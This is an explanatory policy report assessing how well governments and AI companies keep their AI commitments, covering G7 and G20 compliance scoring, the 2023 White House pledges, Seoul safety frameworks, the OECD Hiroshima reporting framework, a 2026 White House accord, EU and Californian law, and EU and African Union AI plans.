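The researchers invite corrections and can change a score when new information appears. They keep all this feedback anonymous. This may encourage officials to come forward, but readers cannot tell whether a government asked for a better score and got one.

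Unlike the G8's official reports on its aid promises, the Toronto scores come from outside researchers, and no government has to respond to them. In Bovens's terms, the researchers pass judgement but cannot require an explanation. A parliament could require one by questioning a minister about a bad score. American legislators have a good opportunity to do this with the Rio report, in which the United States came last of 21 members with 27%.

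### Credit for plans that already existed

A government can comply with a summit commitment even if the summit did not influence it. The Program's rules are inconsistent about such cases. They require "conscious new or altered effort" after the summit, but they also allow a government to comply by chance. Action from before the summit generally does not count, but a government that had already done everything required can receive +1 for not reversing it, and analysts can count a multi-year budget announced shortly before the summit.

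The G7 governments' own account of the small-firms roadmap illustrates the problem. ISED's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, from Canada's industry department, lists "existing and planned" measures by each member. Several are older than the summit of June 2025:

- Britain launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025.
- Japan enacted its AI law in May 2025.
- Germany counts more than €3.5 billion that it has invested under its national AI strategy since 2018.

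The leaders had promised to *sustain* investments, so a government that already had a suitable programme could legitimately comply by keeping it running unchanged. Its score of +1 would be a fair measure of compliance, but not evidence that the commitment had any effect.

Toronto's researchers seem to have distinguished programmes for small firms from general spending on AI. They gave a score of 0 only to Japan and the United States, the only members whose entries in the Canadian list don't mention small firms. The researchers may have had other reasons for those scores.

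The Rome report already had the attribution problem, despite its strict rules. Dawe and colleagues counted two Argentine grant schemes dated 1 November 2021, the first day of the assessment period, so the government must have designed them before the period began. One of the schemes covered six strategic areas, including digital transformation, and may have had little to do with AI.

The Program acknowledges that governments make similar promises in other international forums and in national statements, so nobody can assume that the G7 or G20 caused a decision without tracing how it came about. Tracing 160 decisions a year would be far beyond a volunteer group. But analysts could do a partial check with little effort by applying the same scoring rule to a few countries outside the forum. Peru, for example, is not in the G20, but it belongs to the UN and helped to draft the Council of Europe's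 convention. It would very probably have scored +1 on the New Delhi commitment. If outsiders score as well as members do, there is no reason to credit the communiqué.

### Adjusting for ambition

In March 2026, John Kirton, who directs both research groups, added a method to the coding manual that partly addresses this problem. He classifies each commitment as high or low in ambition, mainly by its verb. High-ambition commitments use verbs that promise more than before, such as "adopt", "build" and "promote", while low-ambition ones use verbs that promise no more, such as "continue", "reaffirm" and "sustain". He then halves the compliance score of low-ambition commitments.

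Halving the scores of the eight commitments that were not high-ambition reduced the interim Kananaskis average from 75% to 61%. Those eight fell to an average of 35%, while the twelve high-ambition commitments stayed at 78%. In the final results, the same adjustment would cut the small-firms commitment from 88% to 44% and leave the energy commitment, which uses "adopt", at 88%.

Kirton's idea addresses the right problem, but he draws the wrong conclusion from the result. Governments' compliance was 78% for ambitious promises and about 70% for less ambitious ones, a gap of about eight points. Kirton halved the second figure to 35%, which widened the gap to 43 points, and then presented the much higher compliance with ambitious promises as perhaps paradoxical.

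The choice of verb is also a poor guide to ambition. The New Delhi commitment says "promote", so the adjustment might well leave its 100% unchanged. Kirton's second test treats a promise merely to attend a meeting as unambitious, and a strict analyst could use it to mark down a promise to hold discussions. It would be better to measure what a government has to do that it isn't already doing, but someone would have to establish every member's starting point.

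### What goes with higher compliance

With decades of scores available, the Toronto researchers have looked for features that distinguish promises governments keep from those they don't. Rapson and Kirton, in *AI for Global Governance*, analysed 5,994 scores for the G7 and 7,940 for the G20, covering summits up to 2021. They found that members had fully met 62% of commitments in the G7 and 54% in the G20. Their regressions then estimated how the likelihood of compliance changed with various features of the summit and the text:

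| Feature | G7 | G20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ministers met before the summit | +30% | +55% |
| The member hosted the summit | +19% | +46% |
| Officials formed a G7 body on the subject | +22% | – |
| The text used more binding language | – | +37% |
| The text gave a multi-year timeframe | – | −37% |
| The text gave a specific date | – | −40% |
| The text mentioned money | – | −55% |

Rapson and Kirton consider ministerial meetings and binding language the most plausible causes of compliance. Ministers who meet can exchange information and coordinate policies, and stronger wording may create urgency. Both explanations are believable, but ministers also tend to meet about subjects their governments already want to act on, and governments accept strong wording more readily when they expect to comply.

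A more basic problem with the finding on ministerial meetings is that the meetings themselves generate some of the evidence behind high compliance scores. Toronto's analysts accept attendance at a meeting as a form of compliance, and two of the nine pieces of evidence for Argentina were ministers' declarations. The correlation could therefore be strong even if no minister changed anything at home afterwards.

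The results on dates and money seem to contradict the usual advice. In the previous section's small set of AI summit promises, money already committed looked like a good sign, but in the G20, mentioning money is associated with the largest fall in compliance. The two may not be comparable, because a G20 text that mentions money often promises to raise it, while Britain had already set aside the money for its AI taskforce.

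Dates may lower the scores without making governments less reliable. Analysts can treat almost any activity as progress on a promise with no date, but they can see when a government is late on a dated one. For promises that span several years, they also work out how much each government should have done by now. If governments promised in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025, for example, the Program would expect $20 billion in the first year. A government that starts slowly therefore loses marks it would have kept under a vaguer text. Governments may also reserve dates for their more difficult promises.

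Research on individual subjects is more favourable to deadlines. Pirzada finds 76% compliance for G7 climate commitments with a deadline, and 79% for those that mention the UN climate convention. Dobson reports 90% for G7 development commitments with a one-year deadline. Kirton lists short deadlines among the factors associated with higher G20 compliance on climate. A one-year deadline may work differently from a distant target, but these figures are averages for commitments that also differ in many other ways.

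Links to an established organisation seem to make only a small difference to compliance. Kirton looked at six G20 subjects that have an obvious international organisation, such as trade with the World Trade Organization and labour with the International Labour Organization. Compliance averaged 74% for these six, against 71% for all subjects. Scores within the six varied more, from 67% for trade to 81% for macroeconomic policy. For AI, it isn't clear which organisation leaders should name. Kirton pairs digital subjects with the ITU, but the G20's AI Principles came from the OECD.

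Rapson and Kirton report that, in their regression models, all these features together account for only 7.3% of the variation in G7 compliance and 8.3% in the G20, on a standard measure. The rest may be due to factors they did not measure, or to chance. The regression correctly predicted 67% of cases not used to fit it, while always guessing that a G7 member would comply would have been right about 62% of the time. A machine-learning model did much better, with 88% for the G7 and 86% for the G20, but predicting compliance well does not necessarily show what would improve it.

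Rapson and Kirton doubt that leaders can achieve much by copying the features of successful commitments, and would prefer to use the predictions to direct help to members that are likely to fall behind. Before the 2026 G7 summit, however, their colleague Kokotsis advised leaders to hold another meeting of energy ministers, set up G7 energy institutions and make ambitious commitments with clear deadlines. Scott, another colleague, recommended making more commitments on AI to increase compliance. Yet G7 leaders roughly doubled their technology commitments, from 33 in 2024 to 70 in 2025, and compliance with the ones that researchers assessed fell from 94% to 91%. Two summits are too few to settle the question, but these results don't support the idea that making more commitments increases compliance.

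Another ministerial meeting costs little, so a host could reasonably try one even if the only evidence for it is a correlation, provided that somebody checks what the ministers do afterwards. Promises with dates score worse, but dropping dates from communiqués for that reason would be a mistake. Scores would probably rise, and it would be harder to tell when a government had failed.

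## Whether companies carry out what they promise governments

Outsiders can confirm about half of what AI companies promised the White House in 2023. At the Seoul summit the following year, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and six had fully done so by the deadline. A government can turn a company's promise into law, which it cannot do with another government's promise. The EU, California and New York have each done this with some of the companies' voluntary commitments.

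### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House on generative AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their promises included red-teaming their models (attacking them to find weaknesses), sharing information about risks, labeling AI-generated images and sound, and protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

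The White House created no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this from public documents in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the commitments' text, and set criteria for a yes. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four indicators, on whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. To pass the first, a company had to identify such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

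Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole group settled the rest. On average, companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had also had the least time to carry out its commitments, came last with four (13%).

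Companies did best where the promise cost them little or helped to sell the product:

| Indicator | Companies that satisfied it, of 16 |
|---|---:|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Establish or join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk named in the commitment | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
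| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies passed the indicator on forums because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator on sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements letting the institute test their models directly. A company could describe either arrangement in a press release as working with the government on safety.

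Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits the individual scores they describe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Google and Amazon each met one, for a total of eight out of a possible 48.

Like a −1 from the Toronto researchers, a zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it published no evidence the researchers could find. Silence about model weights may be prudent, since a detailed description of how a company guards them would help a thief. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything about what they did, so silence on the others broke no promise. Wang and colleagues accept that some secrecy about security is reasonable, but they point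 out that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more.

The same method can also overstate a company's performance. The labelling commitment covers only images and sound, and half of the companies made no models that produce either, yet they received full marks for it. That commitment accounts for four of the 30 points, as many as Apple earned in total. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something that worked against them. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

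In 2024 MIT Technology Review questioned the seven original signatories, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the companies had done some red-teaming and labelling and had invested in safety research, but there was less evidence of progress on sharing information and on reporting. The answers were short and written by the companies themselves, so they are weak evidence on the matters where secrecy is greatest. Outsiders would need access inside a company to tell whether a model lacks protections or the company is keeping them secret.

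It is harder still to tell whether the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before Wang and colleagues scored them, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect how easy it was for each company to sign. The researchers recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they did about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway.

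The wording also gave companies a way to avoid some of their promises. *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, the July 2023 pledge, limits its promises about particular models to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". On one reading, these promises would never have applied to a developer that always stayed slightly behind the leader. The September version closes that gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best one, but it still excludes every model already on sale.

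### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were a more international group, including Zhipu of China, Mistral of France and Samsung of South Korea as well as the largest American developers. Ministers at the summit said they aimed to work on shared risk thresholds, but each company promised to set its own and publish them in a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025.

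The framework had to cover severe risks. Each company was to state the point at which a risk would become intolerable, how it would test whether a model was near that point, and what safeguards it would apply. If safeguards could not keep the risk below that point, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Companies also agreed to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit.

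This was much easier to check than most of the 2023 pledge, but no official body was responsible for collecting and reading the frameworks, so a campaign group, the Midas Project, set up a public tracker. After the deadline, it found that six of the 16 companies had met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had not. That is 50% on the Toronto researchers' scale, compared with 88% for the G7's 2025 AI commitments, though governments could earn some of those marks with existing programmes.

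xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a good example of how the date and the content can come apart. It published a draft framework in time for Paris, but the draft applied only to unspecified future models. A final version followed in August 2025, six months late.

The count had barely changed by the start of 2026. In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, matching the tracker's count of companies that had at least partly met the commitments. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, were among four companies that signed after the Seoul summit, so 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 gives the same total for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Some companies without one may have stopped building frontier models,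 in which case the lack of a framework matters less.

The number of published frameworks doesn't show whether companies follow them, and each company can rewrite its own. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge any such change publicly, which is more than most voluntary promises require. A reviewer checking whether a company kept its word still has to establish first which version of the framework was in force at the time.

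### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Unlike the other two arrangements, the G7's Hiroshima Process has a common questionnaire and an international organisation to collect the answers. G7 ministers agreed a voluntary code of conduct with 11 recommended actions for AI developers in 2023, and asked the OECD to help monitor how companies apply it. The OECD launched the resulting reporting framework in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first cycle, using the reports themselves, a survey of 110 people who work on AI, and interviews with some of those involved.

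The process runs as follows:

1. An organisation decides to take part. It must develop or deploy advanced AI systems and have its base in a member country of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's AI Principles. This leaves out Chinese developers, including Zhipu, which signed at Seoul.
2. It answers 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them, transparency, governance, labelling of AI content, safety research, and human and global interests. It may write as much or as little as it likes.
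3. The OECD publishes the report and analyses the answers as a group.
4. The organisation updates its report every year, if it chooses to follow the OECD's encouragement.

The process has no step for checking whether the answers are true. A company can mention an outside audit in its report, but the form does not separate what an auditor has confirmed from what the company says about itself.

The first reports were due in mid-April 2025, and the OECD published 19 at the start of May. It then accepted more on a rolling basis, and by late November there were 24. Nine came from Japan, seven from the United States and no more than two from any other country. The total overstates how many developers of advanced AI have reported, because deployers and advisers can also take part. One consultancy described how it advises clients, and TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as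 not applicable because it does not deploy advanced systems. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped to design the questionnaire filled it in.

The reports are hard to compare. They range from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen describe the whole company, ten mix company policy with details of particular models, and one is mainly about models. About a third rely heavily on links to other pages, which the company can change or delete after publication. Many of the questions effectively ask whether an organisation does something, which invites the answer yes. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining how they keep personal details out of training data.

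Bogen and colleagues also found that most reports did not clearly separate what a company already does from what it plans or is trying out. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test results. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms and pointed readers to documents they had already published, though they had the resources to write the most detailed answers.

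The OECD could easily fix some of this with a stricter form, such as one that asks for a date beside each practice and requires answers in the report itself. But participation is voluntary. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations that had reported, and their proposal to rank or score the reports met with objections. Companies with weak practices have an obvious reason to avoid comparison. The loose format may also discourage companies with strong practices, because they gain less from reporting when readers can't see that they are better.

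Bogen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and a digital-rights group, want to improve the framework and are fairly generous about it. Their best evidence is that filling in the form helped companies internally by making departments agree on who was responsible for what and exposing gaps in their policies. Companies may benefit more from this exercise than any reader of the reports does. But the OECD only publishes the reports and has no mandate to question a company about its answers or to conclude that they are poor.

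### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on safety controls. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All the companies that signed, except xAI, had made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which scored well on those commitments, did not sign the accord.

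*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the problems are fixed.

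The auditor is a clear improvement on 2023, since an auditor can see what a company keeps from the public and could settle whether a company that scored zero for security neglected it or kept its measures private. But the auditor reports to the board. A board committee can be a reviewing body in Bovens's sense, because it can question managers and its members can help to dismiss them. However, the committee looks after the company, and the company made its promise to the White House. The four layers include no report to the government or the public. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

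When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Action by the commission might be the closest thing to a legal consequence for a company that falsely advertised that it had honoured the accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could receive the auditors' findings, but the companies have not agreed to send them.

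The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news outlet Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord". The White House published the list that evening, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reproduces it. Most of the items are things that a company could do, or fail to do, without anyone outside noticing:

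| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if somebody names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
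| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Only if the company reports it |

The last item is only an aim, so a company could miss the date and still have kept its word. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline. All six companies could therefore meet all their own deadlines before anyone has completed an audit.

The accord also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that helped design the controls it later reviews, or one that agrees to leave the largest risks out of its scope. Either could produce a favourable report that satisfies the accord. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain from stricter qualifications, but her examples are sound whether or not readers trust her.

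Eleven days before the signing, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, had proposed stricter terms. Under these terms, AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep control of what they write and be open about their methods, their results and the access they had. The openness rule would do the most to make the accord checkable, because people outside the boardroom could learn what the evaluator found. Companies could still adopt it voluntarily when they hire their auditors.

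### Where promises became legal duties

The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn such measures into law, and some governments already have. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that describes one way to meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

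Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code, which is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, a company that stays out does not have to explain itself to anyone.

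The code's safety chapter includes the main promise from Seoul. Signatories must write a safety framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office, and submit a report on each powerful model when they put it on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's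 RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties from January 2027. Most other state legislation, according to Duball, concentrates on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions, while Trump continues to oppose a federal law.

Under SB 53, a company still writes its own framework, so the law does not guarantee that the framework is good, but it does make the framework legally enforceable. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it fails to follow the framework or makes a misleading statement about having followed it, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for any company large enough to be covered, and its lawyers may worry more about having to hand over internal documents in court.

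SB 53 also covers the commitment on which companies scored worst, because developers must explain in their frameworks how they secure unreleased model weights. If the law had applied in 2024, Wang and colleagues would have had an explanation to read from each large developer. However, most of the 11 companies that scored zero probably don't train models big enough for the law to cover.

Rules that give regulators more information can leave everyone else with less. At Seoul, companies promised to publish their frameworks. Under the EU code, they must send the full documents to the AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce risk. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will publish anonymized totals instead. Officials in Brussels or Sacramento can now learn far more than they could in 2023, but members of the Canadian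 or Kenyan parliament may not be able to learn much more than before.

These laws also make it uncertain whether the 2023 commitments still apply. The companies intended them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text does not specify whose regulations would count. A company could argue that the AI Act or SB 53 has released it from the commitments, and critics could reply that only a federal law could do that. No body has the authority to decide between them.

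### Whether one report can serve several authorities

A company that operates worldwide could now describe its safety practices to the OECD, the AI Office, California and its own board in the same month. The Hiroshima framework was meant to reduce such duplication, and Bogen and colleagues report that its designers encouraged alignment with other risk management systems. But a company can't submit a Hiroshima report in place of the reports required by the AI Act or SB 53. The answers in Hiroshima reports are mostly too general for a regulator to use, and they don't have to mention any particular model.

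Safety frameworks are the easiest documents to reuse across jurisdictions. The EU code and California's SB 53 both call for a company to set out its thresholds, tests and safeguards, so most of one text could serve both, with some additions. For example, the EU code treats harmful manipulation of people as one of its main systemic risks, but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. A company could satisfy both by covering the broader list of risks, if it were willing to publish in California what it might have preferred to give only to the EU.

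Incidents are harder because the deadlines and definitions differ:

| Authority | What the company must report | Deadline after it learns of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, under the code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Office, under the code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU AI Office, under the code | A death | 10 days |
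| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the EU code gives the company five days to report the theft. In California, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the company may have nothing to report there. Officials who later compared the two registers would find one incident in Europe and none in California, even though nobody had made an error. The problem is much smaller between California and New York, which coordinated their definitions. A company could write one account of an incident and send it to both states within New York's 72-hour deadline.

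Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting incidents are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rules, and does so, then counts as having complied with California's. This is a sensible model because it removes a duplicate report without lowering the standard, but it covers only incidents and only federal rules. The September accord would not qualify because its four layers have no rules on reporting incidents.

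Even if a company sent the same incident report to the AI Office and California, neither would necessarily know that the other had it unless the company told them. California can share incident reports with its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the federal government, but SB 53 makes no similar provision for foreign regulators.

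## Whether regional AI plans are carried out by national governments

The EU could only encourage its member states to write national AI strategies, although it can fine a company that breaks its AI Act. Ten of the 28 members had published a strategy by the June 2019 target date, and 24 of the 27 had one by the end of 2024. It is much harder to establish whether governments then carried out their strategies, partly because few of them publish their evaluations. The African Union started later and with less money, and about 20 of its 55 members had published an AI policy or roadmap by October 2025.

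### What the EU plan asked of governments

The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) followed a declaration of cooperation that every member state had signed that April. Of its 60 measures, 43 were for the Commission, the EU's executive, and 17 were recommendations to national governments. The main recommendation was to adopt a national AI strategy by mid-2019, with investment levels and a description of how the government would carry it out. Governments could instead add AI to a broader strategy, and each could decide its strategy's form and contents.

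The plan also aimed for public and private investment in AI across the EU to total at least €20 billion from 2018 to 2020 and rise to €20 billion a year during the following decade. The Commission promised €1.5 billion of EU research money for the first period and proposed at least €1 billion a year after that. Governments and the Commission agreed to monitor progress annually, but governments had no legal duty to report, whereas parties to the Council of Europe's convention will have one.

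The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021) called on governments to carry out their strategies fully and on time. It added seven priority sectors, including health, transport and farming, and kept the 2018 investment targets.

### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) examines how the Commission ran both versions of the plan. The Court, which is the EU's external auditor, read internal documents, surveyed the 27 national authorities that coordinate AI policy (20 replied) and interviewed three of them.

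The auditors counted ten countries that had published an AI strategy by June 2019. Five of them, including France and Germany, had published theirs before the plan existed, so the plan could have prompted at most the other five. By mid-2023, Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had no strategy.

The count of ten is less reliable than it looks. It includes Lithuania, but EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), in which 12 national audit offices put the same questions to their governments, reports that Lithuania's government never approved the strategy drafted in 2019. The count also leaves out the Netherlands and Ireland, which already had AI measures in broader digital strategies in 2018, as the plan allowed. EUROSAI's chart of countries with dedicated AI strategies similarly includes Albania, which was still drafting one.

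Investment from 2018 to 2020 exceeded the €20 billion target. The plan aimed for Europe to lead the world, but the gap between American and European investment more than doubled over the same period. The Commission had not documented why it chose €20 billion or specified how to measure it, and nobody had divided the sum among the member states. Only nine of the 20 authorities that replied to the auditors had multi-year targets for public spending on AI, so a government could invest almost nothing without missing any target of its own.

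The annual monitoring did not happen. The Commission wrote one internal report, in 2022, which covered only some of its own actions and none of the recommendations to governments. The report did show that 20 of the 38 actions due in 2021 or 2022 were late. The Commission's research centre also compared national strategies in three reports between 2020 and 2022. It found, for example, that national priorities only partly matched the plan's seven sectors. Nobody followed this up, and the Commission then stopped the monitoring.

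A group of national officials was supposed to coordinate this work. According to the European Court of Auditors, the group had no terms of reference, and the Commission consulted it mainly about the EU plans and its own next steps. The group did not discuss research priorities for the plan, apart from some infrastructure projects, even though research took the largest share of public money for AI.

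### Two figures for the same spending

The Commission had promised about €2 billion for AI research and innovation in 2021 and 2022. The auditors found that it had spent €1.4 billion, and blamed the shortfall on the late start of new EU programmes. The Commission replied that it had mobilised more than €3 billion, which would put it well above its target.

Both figures could be correct. The auditors added up grants the Commission had signed, while the Commission counted money in its calls for proposals, an earlier stage. An EU body publishes a call, researchers apply, and the body signs grants with the winners and then pays them, often over several years. The amount can shrink or move to a later year at each step.

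The two sides also identified AI projects differently. EU programmes had no common label for AI spending, so the auditors searched project titles for terms such as "machine learning". This would miss a project that used AI to read medical scans but had a title about cancer. The Commission used newer labels that record the use of AI throughout its main research programme, so its count may include projects where AI is a minor tool. Unless the two sides agree on the stage and the label, nobody can settle whether the Commission kept its promise.

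### The Commission's reply

The auditors' recommendations had eight parts. The European Commission (2024) accepted four and rejected four:

| Recommendation | Reply | The Commission's reason or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess and justify the EU investment target | Accepted | Generative AI has made the 2018 target obsolete |
| Agree on national investment targets | Rejected | Countries might duplicate one another's work in popular areas |
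| Monitor the plan regularly | Accepted | The OECD will help |
| Consider a special funding scheme for small AI firms | Rejected | Existing programmes already support them |
| Give small firms a single access point to AI facilities | Accepted | Existing digital innovation hubs can do this |
| Label AI spending across the whole EU budget | Rejected | The law does not provide for it, and it would add paperwork |
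| Set targets and indicators specific to AI | Rejected | Programmes have their own indicators, and AI changes too fast |
| Do more to get research results used | Accepted | Researchers will answer a questionnaire one to four years after a grant ends |

The Commission agreed to monitor the plan but refused to set each country a share of the target or to label EU spending on AI, both of which would have made monitoring much easier. Its argument against national targets is not very convincing, because governments can agree how much each will contribute to a common total and still choose the projects together. Its argument about labels is better. The agreement accompanying the EU's long-term budget requires tracking of spending on climate, biodiversity and gender equality, but not on AI, so the Commission would need new legal provisions to get the data from everyone who spends EU money.

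The Council of the EU, where ministers from national governments sit, agreed in November 2024 that AI research needed measurable targets, but did not want these to add to the burden on member states or grant recipients.

The auditors could not compel the Commission to accept their recommendations, but they did make it answer each one publicly and give reasons. The EU's financial rules require the Commission to publish those answers with the report. No government that signed an AI summit declaration has had to do anything comparable.

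### What later EU plans changed

The Commission paid for a new round of monitoring, which the OECD reported in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. All 27 governments answered a survey between July and October 2024, and officials from 23 of them gave interviews. This filled the largest gap in the Commission's earlier reviews, which had left out what member states were doing.

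By December 2024, 24 EU countries had AI strategies and the other three were writing them. Only 12 had dedicated budgets for them. More than half said they had evaluated their strategies, but relatively few had published the results. The OECD also found that domestic agendas largely determined the content of governments' AI policies, and that officials wanted more practical guidance on how to meet the EU's goals. This suggests that the plan had more effect on whether governments wrote strategies than on what they put in them.

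The report records activity more than it tests whether governments kept their promises. For example, it counts 91 initiatives on AI in public administration across 24 countries, but the count does not show which of them work or which have been abandoned. Governments also validated the notes about their own countries. The European Commission (2026) describes itself as a co-author of the OECD reports, so the body responsible for the plan helped write the assessment of it. This does not make the figures wrong, but a government that failed to carry out a strategy had several opportunities to understate the failure.

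The Commission has since adopted another plan, the Apply AI Strategy, which aims to get businesses and public services to use AI. The AI Board, where member states discuss AI policy, is using the OECD's findings as a starting point for updating national plans. The Commission also intends its new AI Observatory, which had not yet opened in May 2026, to use the OECD's method for estimating investment. If the observatory publishes regular figures for each country, it will provide much of the monitoring that governments and the Commission agreed on in 2018.

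Another change, the Digital Decade programme, has more legal force. The EU adopted it as a decision in 2022, and it requires member states to draw up national roadmaps towards common digital targets for 2030. The auditors describe one target as 75% of firms using AI, compared with 8% in 2021. The OECD describes it as 75% of firms using digital technologies, including cloud computing, data analytics and AI. If using cloud computing alone counts, a country could reach the target without any more firms adopting AI.

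### The African Union's strategy

In the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), Amani Abou-Zeid, then the union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, urged governments to speed up the strategy's "domestication", meaning its adoption into national policy. Member states are to write national AI strategies, give priority to AI skills and raise money at home. The African Union Commission is to draw up a five-year implementation plan, hold an annual conference on AI safety and look for funding.

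The work covers 15 action areas and runs from 2025 to 2030. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, says the first two years are for research, public engagement and partnerships to raise money. The African Union will then review progress and carry out specific policies. The first phase therefore ends in December 2026, and a midterm review is due in 2027.

The review is one of three planned ways to monitor the strategy, along with an index of how ready African countries are for AI and a continental dashboard. It is unclear how far the index and the dashboard have progressed. The dashboard could be more useful for accountability than the index if it shows what each government committed to do and by when.

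*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025), by the Ghanaian technology publication Tech Labari, found that about 34 African countries, including Chad and Sierra Leone, had not released any AI policy or roadmap by October 2025. Roughly 20 had, or a little over a third. EU countries had reached a similar share by June 2019, six months after the EU's plan. Neither figure is a good measure of the regional plan's influence, because Mauritius, Egypt and Rwanda, like France and Germany, had acted before their region's plan existed.

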